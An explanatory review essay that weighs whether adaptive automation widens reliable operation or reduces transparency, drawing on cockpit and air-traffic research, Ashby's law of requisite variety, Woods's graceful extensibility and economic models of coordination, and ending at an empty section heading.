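# Adaptive automation: does it widen the range of reliable operation or reduce transparency?

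## What adaptive automation is and what the two claims say

Adaptive automation is automation that changes its own behaviour, or its share of the work, as conditions change. Fixed automation, also called static automation, keeps the rules and division of work its designers chose. Researchers began studying adaptive automation for military cockpits in the 1970s. The idea now extends to air traffic control, nuclear plants, flight control systems that retune themselves, and AI agents that do office work.

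*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a 1997 experiment in which Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers the Descent Advisor, a decision aid that calculates the best descent path for an arriving aircraft. The fixed version ran the whole time, while the adaptive version came on only when traffic density passed a threshold. Measured by pupil response and heart rate, the controllers' workload, meaning the mental demand the task placed on them, was lower with the adaptive version.

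Defenders of adaptive automation say it stays reliable in conditions where a fixed system fails. Critics say a system that keeps changing is harder to understand, predict and correct. For example, a controller may not know during a rush whether the advisor is about to appear or disappear.

### Three things that go by the same name

With the Descent Advisor, tasks move between a person and a machine. Each move is a handoff, and the person has to keep track of who has the task. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) uses "adaptive" more broadly, to also cover changes in when a task comes up, what information reaches the person and how it reaches them. Its examples include a phone that goes silent when its owner's calendar shows an appointment, and a car's map that shows more detail in town than on the highway.

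Control engineers call a controller "adaptive" if it changes its own settings as it runs, altering the relation between its input and output. For example, a flight controller might estimate how strongly the aircraft responds to the rudder, and command more rudder once damage has weakened the response. An AI model that keeps learning after its release is also adaptive in this sense. The flyball governor on a steam engine is not, because it opens and closes a valve as the engine's speed varies, but the relation between speed and valve stays the same. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, classes it as ordinary feedback control. When a controller adapts, the pilot or user may have exactly as much to do as before, and the display may not show that the machine will respond differently to the next input.

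The newest use of the word is for AI agents, which are AI models that choose their own steps and use software tools to complete a task. The fixed counterpart of an agent is a script, a program that does an office task in a set sequence of steps. A script for entering invoices might copy the total from one position on the page into one box on a form. If a supplier moves the total, the script copies the wrong number or stops. An agent can look for the total wherever it is, but it may also use different steps in the software from one day to the next.

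Evidence about one of these systems does not necessarily apply to the others. A controller that retunes itself within narrow bounds may involve no handoffs, and a well-designed cockpit handoff is not evidence of whether an agent will delete the wrong file.

### Who or what starts the change

In both adaptive and adaptable automation, the division of work between the operator and the machine can change during operation. The machine starts the change in adaptive automation, while only the operator can do so in adaptable automation. Airliners have used adaptable automation for decades. The handbook chapter *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes the usual pattern. Pilots handle both course and height during takeoff, may give the height profile to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take one of them back for the landing.

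Many writers do not distinguish between the two terms. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) count the operator's command as a trigger, meaning an event or measurement that makes the automation change. Feigh and colleagues do the same. A benefit credited to "adaptive" automation may therefore come from a system in which the operator made every decision.

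O'Hara and Higgins list six kinds of trigger: the operator's command, the operator's measured state, the operator's performance, the state of the plant, an event, and any combination of these. Four cover most designs in the literature, and each has a known weakness.

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator command | A pilot hands navigation to the autopilot | Takes attention, often when the operator has least to spare |
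| Event | An aircraft's defences switch on when a weapon delivery sequence begins | Designers must foresee the event, and the trigger ignores how the operator is coping |
| Performance | Target-recognition software switches on when an operator's accuracy falls below a threshold | The measure lags, by tens of seconds or by many minutes |
| Measured operator state | Automation takes over a task when heart rate or pupil size indicates overload | Sensors can be costly, unwelcome to the wearer and sensitive to brief fluctuations |

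The choice of trigger also determines what a person would have to watch to anticipate a change. A controller can count the aircraft on a radar screen but can't see a trigger such as a change in their own pupils.

### Reliability, transparency and predictability

The range of reliable operation is the set of conditions in which a system's failure rate stays below a stated limit. Fixed automation's performance often falls sharply outside the conditions its designers planned for, which engineers call brittleness.

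Transparency is how far people can find out what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. According to Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, pilots of highly automated aircraft were asking these questions aloud by the end of the 1980s and should never have needed to.

Predictability is a narrower concept. It is how accurately a given person can foresee a system's next action from what that person sees and knows. The adaptive Descent Advisor follows a simple rule, so a controller who knows the threshold and can see the traffic count can say exactly when it will come on. Without the count on the screen, the same software causes automation surprises, in which automation does something its operator did not expect. Many adaptive systems have fixed switching rules, but whether a person can predict them depends on whether that person knows the rule and can see the input.

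A system can be predictable even when its users don't know why it behaves as it does. Inagaki gives the example of an engine that catches fire during takeoff. In a commercial aircraft, the fire bell may stay silent until the plane has climbed to a certain altitude, such as 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it has passed the speed at which the crew must commit to flying. A pilot who has learned this can predict the silence without knowing why the designers wanted it. The silence also hides the system's current state, because during that time the bell is silent whether or not the sensors have detected a fire.

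Adaptive automation can also be easy to explain but hard to predict. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulation in which one person supervised an uncrewed aircraft and a ground robot while watching a map for changes. Software took over identifying targets if the person caught fewer than half of the changes. That rule is simple, and a log would show afterwards why the software came on. But the operator could not reliably predict when the software would take over, because people do not know when they have missed a change and so cannot work out what share they have caught.

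### The dispute from 1988 to 2007

The idea of adaptive allocation came out of a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois in 1974. By Inagaki's account, the researchers were trying to get artificial intelligence to work in a cockpit and found that pilot and computer sometimes chose courses of action that were each reasonable but conflicted. Designers at the time divided work using lists of what people and machines each do better. The engineer William Rouse, who took part in this early work, asked why a task should belong permanently to a person or a machine.

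By 1988 Rouse had turned this into a set of requirements for what he called adaptive aiding. In the passage Prinzel quotes, the aid does more and becomes simpler to interact with as the demands on the person rise. Rouse added that the aid would probably have to start the change itself, because a person with enough attention left to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without one.

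Adaptive aiding was meant to correct the rigidity of earlier aids. Andes and Rouse (1992), in *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems*, wrote that most aids for operators of complex systems had failed because they were never put into service or were not used once they were. They blamed designs that automated whatever a computer could do and left the rest to people. They supported adaptive aiding, but their design principles include a warning, taken from work published in 1987, that changes started by the aid can confuse the user and that designers must provide some way to avoid this.

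In a 1991 set of guidelines, Billings, a NASA researcher, wrote that aircraft automation should be both predictable, meaning that people can foretell its behaviour from observation or experience, and adaptable, meaning that it can change with circumstances. (He used "adaptable" for changes that the machine makes as well as for options that the pilot picks.) He called the two properties "in a sense, opposites", since highly adaptive behaviour is hard to predict. But he credited Fadden, of Boeing, with the point that such pairs are not true opposites, though more attention to one property may mean less for the other, and a designer has to find the balance. Billings compared automation with people, who adapt better than any machine and whom airlines make predictable through training, standard procedures and regular checks. He concluded that adaptability has to be limited in any automation that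 a human must monitor.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave the fullest early theory of adaptive automation in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*. They argued that pilots of aircraft with fixed automation risk losing track of the system, monitoring it badly and forgetting how to fly by hand, and that automation that switches on and off with demand might avoid these problems. They described four ways to trigger it: set events, measurements of workload, bodily signals, and computer models of how the pilot is likely to perform. They acknowledged that design guidance rested mostly on what they called "armchair" analysis, and that hardly any studies showed whether pilots could use adaptive aids efficiently.

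Billings and the researcher David Woods objected in 1994 that a truly adaptive system may behave in ways its user cannot predict. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo related this worry to situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They wrote that automation can already weaken situation awareness by taking the operator out of the work, and that automation that switches itself on and off without warning could weaken it further. They answered that several simulation studies had found the opposite, but conceded that nobody knew whether those results would hold in practice.

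Miller and Parasuraman replied in 2007 by giving the decision back to the operator, which makes the system more predictable but adds some workload. They proposed that the operator delegate to automation as a supervisor delegates to a trained team. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft, based on a sports team's playbook. The operator names a "play", such as denying the enemy the use of an airfield, and supplies a target, a home base and two meeting points. Software works out the rest of the plan or reports that it cannot. The operator can finish in as few as five selections, or specify the mission in far more detail. Miller and Parasuraman concede a good deal to Billings and Woods, because they defend automation whose role can vary but accept that it is somewhat less predictable when the machine chooses the moment of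 change.

Designers of ordinary software had the same argument. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) describe one camp that expected adaptation to improve performance and another that expected it to disorient users. Gajos and colleagues examined how often the adaptation was right separately from how easily people could predict it.

### The claims in a form that evidence could refute

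Defenders claim that adaptive automation widens the range of reliable operation, which is the set of conditions in which a system's failure rate is below the highest rate anyone is willing to accept. In the strong version of the claim, the adaptive system is reliable in every condition where the fixed system is, and in others too. In the weaker version, the adaptive system may be unreliable in some conditions where the fixed system is reliable, but it is reliable in a larger share of the conditions it will meet in use.

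Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 landings. A fixed controller stays within that limit in crosswinds of up to 20 knots, and an adaptive one does so in crosswinds of up to 30. In icing, however, the adaptive controller exceeds the limit while the fixed one stays within it. The strong claim is then false, and whether the weak claim is true depends on how often the aircraft meets icing and how often it meets crosswinds between 20 and 30 knots.

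An experimenter would refute the claim by running both versions through the same conditions and finding that the adaptive version's range is no larger. This takes more data than most studies collect. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials without a failure in each condition. A lower workload or a better average score is useful to know, but neither measures the range.

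The critics claim that, given equal training and equally good displays, people who use the adaptive version will be worse at saying what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. An experimenter can test this by pausing a simulation at random moments, asking those three questions and comparing the scores. If users of the adaptive version do as well or better, the claim is false for that system. Situation awareness scores are relevant to the claim only if the questions are about the automation. In the robot simulation, they were about things like the threat from enemy units, which an operator could judge correctly without knowing what the software would do next.

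One claim concerns failure rates and the other concerns what people know, so both can be true of the same system, or both false. One of Billings's examples was the MD-11 airliner, which was then entering service. After certain failures it reconfigured its own subsystems, which let it cope with more failures. The pilots could call up a diagram of the fault, but only afterward and if they had time. Billings expected pilots to find it harder to keep track as such functions multiplied.

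The two properties can still affect each other, because the system whose failures are counted includes the operator. Some high-performance aircraft had a function that levelled the plane off at a chosen altitude. The function worked properly and would have succeeded every time if tested alone, but the plane approached the altitude so fast that pilots, according to Billings, did not trust it to level off there. They tried to slow the climb themselves, which switched the function off.

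## Why a varied response extends reliability and when it becomes hard to predict

A machine that always does the same thing can cope only with the conditions that suit that action, so it needs a wider range of actions to cope with more conditions. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) turned this idea into a theorem, which he named the law of requisite variety. The theorem supports the defenders of adaptive automation, though less directly than it first seems to, and it also helps to show when the critics are right.

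### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby defines regulation as keeping some important quantity within acceptable limits despite outside disturbances. An autopilot, for example, keeps an aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll within limits despite gusts, uneven engine thrust and passengers moving about. Ashby models this as a game played on a table, where each row is a disturbance and each column is a possible response. The regulator selects a column after the row is set, and the cell where they meet is the outcome.

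Ashby's law assumes that the regulator knows the disturbance before it responds, and that any single response would produce a different outcome for every disturbance. Ashby proves that under these conditions the number of outcomes cannot be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. To produce the same outcome every time, the regulator needs a different response for each disturbance. If there are more disturbances than responses, it cannot avoid producing more than one outcome.

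For example, suppose eight equally likely gusts turn an aircraft off its heading by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 degrees. If the autopilot can turn it back by only 0 or 4 degrees, it can ignore the four weaker gusts and correct the four stronger ones by 4 degrees. The aircraft ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees off, and no other pair of responses leaves fewer than four outcomes. With eight responses, one matching each gust, the autopilot can return the aircraft to its heading every time.

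Ashby usually measures variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. In bits, the variety of a set of equally likely possibilities is the number of times one must halve the set to leave a single possibility. Eight possibilities have a variety of 3 bits, two have 1 bit and one has 0 bits.

| Responses available | Fewest possible outcomes | The same in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
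| 2 | 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 |

Ashby wrote that the law of requisite variety "owes nothing to experiment". It is a fact about how one can arrange entries in a table, so no new device can overcome it. For the same reason, it cannot show that any particular machine is reliable. It sets a minimum number of responses, but a machine that meets this minimum may still have the wrong responses or use them at the wrong time.

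The regulator also needs enough information. Ashby shows that its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. If the autopilot's sensors can only tell weak gusts from strong ones, it receives 1 bit and can regulate no better with eight responses than with two. One of Ashby's exercises applies this limit to a ship whose bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of 50 rudder positions every second, a total of about 6.3 bits per second. If these orders are enough to keep the ship safe, the disturbances that threaten it, such as gusts, traffic and shoals, cannot exceed that rate.

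A varied response based on a wrong reading can be worse than no response. If the autopilot mistakes the 1-degree gust for the 8-degree one, it turns the aircraft back 8 degrees and leaves it 7 degrees off on the other side. A controller that adjusts its own settings can also become unstable.

### Reliability without adaptive automation

Ashby asks only that outcomes stay within the acceptable set, which may contain more than one outcome. If a heading within 4 degrees of the right one is acceptable, the autopilot with two responses is already reliable in all eight gusts, and six more responses would not widen its range of reliable operation.

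Some systems block disturbances without responding to them. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of blow to almost nothing, with a fencer, who wears no armour and has to see and parry each thrust. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online encyclopaedia article, uses such buffering to criticise the slogan that only variety can destroy variety. Its example is a bacterium that uses two actions, moving at random more often or less often, to find food and avoid poison in a complex environment.

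This objection applies to the slogan more than to the theorem, because Ashby extends the theorem to cases where an outcome appears several times in a column. Suppose the aircraft is so stable that, for any one response, four different gusts lead to the same heading. The aircraft then removes 2 of the 3 bits, and two responses can be enough to remove the last one. An engineer can therefore sometimes widen the range by building a sturdier or more stable machine, without giving the operator anything new to predict.

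Fixed automation can also respond in varied ways, as the steam-engine governor does. The autopilot with eight responses follows a single rule, turning the aircraft back by as much as the gust turned it. The law therefore supports varied responses, whether the automation is fixed or adaptive.

Adaptive automation has an advantage once the rule no longer fits the aircraft. Suppose damage halves the effect of the rudder. The old rule then corrects only half of each gust and leaves the aircraft between half a degree and 4 degrees off its heading, with eight different outcomes again. Ashby would count the state of the rudder as part of the disturbance, which makes sixteen combinations of gust and rudder. A controller that reacts only to the gust gives the same command for a given gust in both rudder states. One that also estimates the strength of the rudder can double its commands after the damage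 and return the aircraft to its heading, if the weakened rudder still has enough travel.

### What an observer can predict

A good regulator keeps disturbances from showing in the variable it controls. Ashby imagines choosing between two water baths after testing each for a day. The better bath is the one whose temperature record shows no trace of the heat and cold that reached it. Similarly, passengers on a plane with a good autopilot cannot tell whether the air outside is gusty. This does not harm them, but a pilot who may have to take over loses useful information about the conditions.

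The pilot can work out which gust hit the aircraft by looking at the autopilot's correction, because holding the heading steady through eight gusts takes a different correction for each. A display that shows only the heading omits this information.

Ashby's theorem concerns outcomes and does not cover a person who watches the regulator, so applying his numbers to such a person is an illustration, not part of his proof. An observer who sees neither the gust nor the rule faces eight equally likely corrections, or 3 bits of uncertainty about what the autopilot will do, compared with 1 bit for the autopilot with two responses. Going from two responses to eight therefore removes all 2 bits of uncertainty about the heading but adds 2 bits to this observer's uncertainty about the correction.

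If an autopilot's rule is deterministic, the same gust always gets the same correction. An observer who sees the gust and knows the rule can then predict the correction with certainty for either autopilot. More variety makes such a machine less predictable only to people who don't know the input or the rule.

More varied corrections make the heading steadier. Defenders of adaptive automation care about the heading, while critics care about the corrections. Ashby gives the similar example of a searchlight following an aircraft. The beam's angle to the ground varies widely, while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero.

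An observer who sees the gust may still be unable to predict the autopilot's correction if the automation has a hidden trigger. Suppose the autopilot makes full corrections half the time and gentler ones the other half, depending on the pilot's heart rate. A pilot who knows both rules but not which one is active has 1 bit of uncertainty about each correction, which a light showing the active rule would remove.

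Random choice is harder to deal with because displaying the inputs cannot help. It can also make regulation worse. In Ashby's more general version of the law, the minimum variety of outcomes, in bits, equals the variety of the disturbance, plus the randomness that remains in the response once the disturbance is known, minus the total variety of the response. If 1 of the autopilot's 3 bits of variety is random, the minimum rises from 0 to 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 bit, and the autopilot can no longer hold a single heading.

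Random choice does not disturb the heading if the autopilot has more responses than it needs. Suppose it can make each correction in two equally good ways, which gives it 4 bits of variety in all. It can then choose between the two at random and still hold the heading, since 3 + 1 − 4 = 0, but a pilot who knows everything except the result of the random choice still faces 1 bit of uncertainty. Similarly, an AI agent that picks at random between several working routes through the same software may finish the task every time, but a user could not predict which buttons it will press.

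If the rule changes, a person may be confident but wrong. Suppose a controller that keeps learning swaps its responses to two of the eight gusts. A pilot who learned the old rule will now mispredict both. Someone who had a full record of the controller's experience and knew how it learns could in principle work out the new rule. A pilot in flight cannot do that, so for the pilot, the controller's past acts as a hidden trigger for its responses.

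A rule can also be too long to learn. Three separate disturbances with eight possible values each make 512 combinations. If the right correction is the sum of three simple ones, a pilot can learn the rule in a sentence. If every combination has its own response, the pilot would have to memorise all 512, and it helps little that the rule is deterministic.

### Brittleness and graceful extensibility

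Ashby's table lists every disturbance. In practice, a ninth gust may arrive that nobody listed, and none of the eight responses may suit it. David Woods, who had criticised adaptive systems with Billings in 1994, later built a theory about such surprises. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) uses "resilience" to mean a capacity to adapt that keeps a system working when events challenge it. He notes that people also use the word for recovering after a setback and for absorbing a greater range of disruptions.

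*Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) sets out Woods's theory in detail. Woods measures brittleness by how fast performance falls near or past the limit of what a system can handle. He calls the opposite graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch further when surprised. He derives ten statements from the assumptions that resources are always finite and change never stops. Every unit, whether a machine, a team or a company, has a limited capacity to adapt. As it uses up that capacity, it comes closer to failing and needs help from neighbouring units. They may provide it, or they may make things worse by pursuing their own goals, which is a problem of coordination between decision-makers.

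Two systems can have the same range of reliable operation but differ in graceful extensibility. Suppose two controllers stay below one failure in 1,000 landings in crosswinds of up to 20 knots. At 22 knots, one fails in 1 of every 5 landings and the other in 1 of every 500. Their ranges are the same if the limit is one failure in 1,000, but the first is far more brittle. Adaptive automation can also be brittle. An autopilot that compensates for growing damage until the rudder reaches the end of its travel may fail more suddenly, and with less warning, than a simpler one that let the aircraft drift earlier.

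An experimenter can test for brittleness by making the conditions steadily harder and plotting the failure rate. People who did not design the system should choose some of the conditions and keep them secret until the test, so that it includes surprises. Other parts of the theory are hard or impossible to refute. No record of events, however long, could disprove the claim that surprises will keep happening, and the claim that every unit has a limited capacity follows from the assumption that resources are finite.

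The most useful prediction is that a system fails when it runs out of spare capacity, and that systems do better if they detect early that they are running out and get help. Testing this requires a measure of spare capacity. This is easy to calculate for a rudder, since one that can move 25 degrees and is already at 18 has 7 degrees left. Moerman and colleagues say that no such measure exists yet for an organisation.

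Their study, which they call a first attempt to assess the theory, examined the Fyra V250, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels. It entered service on 9 December 2012 after years of delay. The operators withdrew it on 17 January 2013, after one train lost a base plate because of ice and others kept breaking down. The researchers compared reports, videos and internal memos with 24 statements from the theory and found that 21 matched.

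That result is weaker than it looks, because the three statements without a match cover much of what separates the theory from the common observation that complicated projects run into unplanned problems. They concern spare capacity, risk as a function of spare capacity, and the difference between ordinary capacity and the extra capacity a system finds near its limits. One of the 21 matches is also doubtful, because in their notes on it the researchers describe traditional risk management and say that this does not reflect the theory's idea. A single researcher coded all the material, and the study had no successful train to compare with the failed one. The study offers little evidence that graceful extensibility makes systems more reliable, and none about adaptive automation.

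### Competency, workload and unpredictability

Designers can make a machine easier to supervise by giving it fewer responses, but under Ashby's law it may then cope with fewer disturbances. Drawing on Introna (1997), Moerman and colleagues describe the same problem in management. Managers want to limit the variety of what an organisation does to control it, but if they limit it too much, the organisation can no longer deal with its environment.

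In 2005 Miller, Funk, Goldman and colleagues proposed a trade-off for automation between a system's competency, the operator's workload and the system's unpredictability to the operator. One can read competency as the range of situations that the operator and the machine can handle together. To handle more situations, one of them has to choose from more responses. This gives the operator more to do if the operator chooses, while the operator may not know what to expect if the machine chooses. A designer can avoid both problems by leaving out some of the responses, but the system then handles fewer situations.

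Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of a manager who can tell an assistant "Get me to LAX on Monday" or specify the booking site, a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. The short instruction saves work but leaves the manager less sure what the trip will look like.

Miller also lists the levels of authority a supervisor can hand over. With full authority, the automation acts without reporting back. At lower levels it reports what it did, acts unless the supervisor steps in, waits for approval, or only recommends. Waiting for approval prevents most surprises, but the supervisor has to read a plan each time. The level can differ from task to task within one mission. An operator using a drone to photograph a target might require approval for takeoff, give full authority for the flight to the target, and ask only for a recommendation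 on the photograph. Miller argues that the supervisor must hand over some authority, because otherwise delegation saves no work.

Miller (2014) later applied the same reasoning to transparency in *Delegation and transparency*. If automation is to save people any mental work, they usually cannot be aware of everything it is doing and why. He concluded that the delegation should determine what the automation reports. For example, a manager who asks an assistant to book a non-stop flight needs to know if there isn't one, but not how the assistant compared the fares.

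In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) proposed a design for controlling military robots. They made the critics' argument that if automation adapts without the user's approval or knowledge, the harm from its unpredictability may outweigh its benefit. They wanted the operator to decide when to hand over tasks, but warned that this could also cause problems, such as uneven workload and time lost in switching between tasks. The paper describes only the design and planned experiments, so the warning about unpredictability was their judgement rather than an experimental finding.

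The trade-off is not a law like Ashby's, because some designs can improve one of the three without making another worse. In the gust example, suppose the eight-response autopilot replaces the two-response one and the pilot is shown the size of each gust. The aircraft now stays on its heading, the pilot can predict every correction as well as before, and the rule is no harder to remember. Gajos and colleagues found supporting evidence in real software, where raising the accuracy and the predictability of an adaptive interface made users much more satisfied. Even Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, expected flexible delegation to improve situation awareness, workload balance and overall performance together.

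Johnson's *Teaming with Technology*, a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, found that adaptive automation reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Workload and performance can therefore improve together, but this does not refute the trade-off, because the analysis measured trust and not unpredictability. The gains may have come with more frequent surprises for operators.

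The trade-off is therefore better seen as a feature of common designs, in which triggers are hidden or rules are long. Designers can often avoid it with a clearer display, a simpler rule, or training that lets operators learn the rule when they are not busy. These remedies work for foreseen disturbances, but when a system invents a response to an unforeseen one, the operator cannot have learned that response in advance. The operator can still expect the system to pursue the same goal, such as holding the heading. To know how it will do so, the operator must either follow its reasoning at the time, which takes effort, or wait and see what it does.

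## Economic models of adapting and coordinating

Engineers can automate a task whose conditions vary either by simplifying the surroundings until an inflexible machine can work in them, or by building a machine flexible enough for the surroundings as they are. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, called the first approach environmental control. His main example of the second was machine learning, in which software learns a task from a large set of examples.

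Car factories use robots to fit windscreens because the same kind of new car reaches the robot repeatedly. Repair firms send technicians, who have to remove the broken windscreen and prepare the frame before fitting a new one. In warehouses that used equipment from Kiva Systems, a robotics company Amazon bought in 2012, robots carried shelves across a level floor, and people did the less regular work of picking and packing.

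Controlling a machine's environment can make the machine look more adaptive than it is. Autor compared the Google self-driving car of that time to a train on invisible tracks, because it found its way by checking its sensor readings against detailed maps that people had prepared. The car braked and turned for pedestrians and other cars, but its human operator had to take over if it met an unexpected detour, or a crossing guard instead of a traffic signal.

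In Ashby's terms, controlling the environment removes disturbances, while making a machine flexible gives it more responses to them. Regular surroundings also make a machine more predictable, because it keeps doing the same thing. Machine learning loses some of that predictability, and Autor observed that programmers cannot get an explanation of such a program's behavior from the program itself. He did not calculate when the extra flexibility is worth the loss, but other economists have built models to do so.

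### When a better decision is harder to match

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, modelled a company in which two people make linked decisions. At a retailer, for example, one person decides which product to recommend to a customer and the other decides which product to have in stock. Both want the company to earn as much as possible, but the person in charge of stock cannot see the recommendation. The journal version, *Artificial intelligence adoption and system-wide change* (2024), reaches the same main conclusions.

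The model has six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ (rho) | How often the usual choice, such as the best-selling product, is the right recommendation |
| α (alpha) | What the company earns if the recommendation is right |
| γ (gamma) | What it earns if the stock matches the recommendation, right or wrong |
| β (beta) | What it earns if both happen together, which is more than α + γ |
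| m | How far the two decisions can earn money separately, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely) |
| c | The cost of a message telling the second person about an unusual recommendation |

Economists call m modularity. Agrawal and colleagues treat Amazon as a company with a high m, because a customer may buy a product that is in stock even if another would have suited them better. Stitch Fix, which chooses clothes and posts them to customers, has a low m, because it gains nothing from having had the clothes in stock if the customer sends them back.

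Under a fixed rule, the retailer always recommends the best-seller. This is right a share ρ of the time, and the stock always matches because everyone knows what the recommendation will be. The company earns

m(ρα + γ) + (1 − m)ρβ.

Now an AI system predicts the right product for each customer, and the first person follows it. The recommendation is always right. The second person still does best by stocking the best-seller, because the model assumes so many other products that any particular one is almost never the right guess. The stock therefore matches only a share ρ of the time, and the company earns

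m(α + ργ) + (1 − m)ρβ.

The second payoff minus the first is m(1 − ρ)(α − γ). When the usual choice is wrong, adapting gains α but loses γ, so adaptation without communication raises the payoff only if α exceeds γ. The β term cancels because, under either arrangement, both decisions are right only when the best-seller is the right choice.

With communication, the first person sends a message whenever the recommendation is not the best-seller, which happens a share 1 − ρ of the time. Both decisions are then always right, and the company earns

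m(α + γ) + (1 − m)β − (1 − ρ)c.

The fixed rule needs no messages, because the second person already knows what the first will do. With m = 1, ρ = 0.7, α = 10 and c = 1, the payoffs are:

| Arrangement | γ = 6 | γ = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 13 | 19 |
| Adaptive, no messages | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Adaptive, with messages | 15.7 | 21.7 |

The better recommendations more than make up for the mismatches when a match is worth 6, but not when it is worth 12. In that case, the company would do better to keep recommending the best-seller unless it can send messages.

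Messages matter most when each decision is worth nothing without the other. If m = 0 and β = 20, the company earns 14 with either the fixed rule or silent adaptation, but 19.7 with messages. If ρ is close to 1, adaptation gains little under any arrangement. Agrawal and colleagues mention the Book of the Month Club, which began in 1926 by sending every subscriber the same book.

The model puts a value on predictability, and both sides of the dispute over adaptive automation can use it. A pilot who has to coordinate with an autopilot is like the person in charge of stock. If a mismatch is very harmful, the critics are right that a predictable machine can be better than one that makes better choices unseen. But the loss comes from hiding the choice, and a controller who can count the aircraft that trigger the Descent Advisor, for example, can coordinate with it without a message.

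### Imperfect predictions and messages

Agrawal and colleagues assume that every prediction is right and every message gets through. They wrote that relaxing either assumption would complicate the model without changing its qualitative lessons. That is true of the value of communication, but not of the rule that silent adaptation is worthwhile whenever α exceeds γ.

Suppose the prediction is correct 90 per cent of the time, whichever product is right, and that its mistakes always point to some product other than the best-seller. The first person then recommends the best-seller only 63 per cent of the time. With γ = 6, silent adaptation earns 9 + 0.63 × 6 = 12.8, which is less than the 13 from the fixed rule, even though α is larger than γ. At this accuracy, α has to be at least 1.85 times γ for silent adaptation to do as well as the fixed rule.

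Messages make the company less dependent on accurate predictions, because the stock then matches even a wrong recommendation. With 90 per cent accuracy and γ = 6, adaptation with messages earns 14.6. It earns more than the fixed rule when accuracy is above about 75 per cent, whether γ is 6 or 12.

If the predictions are perfect but some messages fail, the second person stocks the best-seller and misses whenever a message doesn't arrive. With γ = 12, adaptation still beats the fixed rule if more than a quarter of the messages get through. Wrong predictions and failed messages together do more damage. With 90 per cent accuracy and 80 per cent of messages getting through, the company earns 19.7, compared with 19 under the fixed rule, so most of the advantage of adapting is lost.

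A message to a person may also arrive too late, or describe what the machine is doing without making clear how to respond. In the model, the second person always knows the matching action and has time to take it, but a pilot in an emergency may lack the knowledge or the time. The cost c also leaves out reorganising a company so that people can send and use messages. *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (2024), a companion paper by the same economists, argues that processes designed for coordination under fixed rules can hold back AI, and that AI becomes more worthwhile as those processes become cheaper to change.

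### Adapting by degrees

Agrawal and colleagues treat a recommendation as either right or wrong, with no degrees in between. Dessein and Santos's earlier model, in *Adaptive Organizations* (2006), lets each employee depart from the plan by any amount. An employee learns about local conditions, adjusts a task to suit them, and tries to tell the colleagues whose work has to fit with it. Each message gets through with probability p. The loss from a mismatch, either with local conditions or between tasks, grows with the square of its size.

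The best response is to make only part of the adjustment that local conditions call for. That part is

f / (f + b(n − t)(1 − p)),

where f is the importance of fitting local conditions, b is the importance of fitting other tasks, n is the number of tasks and t is the number that each employee handles. With two employees, one task each, and f and b equal, an employee who cannot communicate should make half the adjustment. If demand is 10 units above plan, this employee should produce 5 extra. The share rises to two-thirds if half the messages get through, and to the whole adjustment if they all do.

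In this model, some adaptation is always worthwhile, however important coordination is, because a small departure from the plan causes colleagues very little trouble. The model suits tasks that allow small adjustments, such as an autopilot applying slightly more rudder than usual. It fits less well when the choice is all-or-nothing, such as whether an AI agent deletes a file.

A company can also avoid the need for messages by giving connected tasks to the same employee, although people work faster when they specialise. The benefit is small at first and then grows quickly as each employee takes on more tasks. With twelve tasks, no communication, and f and b equal, employees should make 8 per cent of the adjustment if they have one task each, 14 per cent if they have six, and all of it if one employee has all twelve. Moderately broad jobs often give up much of the gain from specialising without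 allowing much adaptation, so Dessein and Santos expect companies to be either rigid, with narrow jobs and little communication, or very adaptive, with broad jobs and a lot of communication.

Dessein and Santos cite evidence that fits this pattern. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found in 1998 that companies with self-managed teams and broad job descriptions also had more staff using email and computers. This correlation could have other causes, such as large or well-run companies adopting every new practice at once. Dessein and Santos also quote an account of Kodak, where separate groups designed the parts of a camera at the same time. They made changes, often improvements, without telling one another, and the parts usually did not fit together.

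The theory is about people with a common goal, so it applies to automation only by analogy. Giving one machine all the connected tasks removes the need for messages between machines, but an operator still has to follow what it does. A later model, in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016), is relevant to the operator because it deals with scarce attention. It shows that an organisation in this position should let only a few tasks adapt, coordinate those through communication, and keep the rest to the plan. By the same reasoning, a cockpit with ten adaptive functions might work better if eight of them were fixed.

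### What a failure costs

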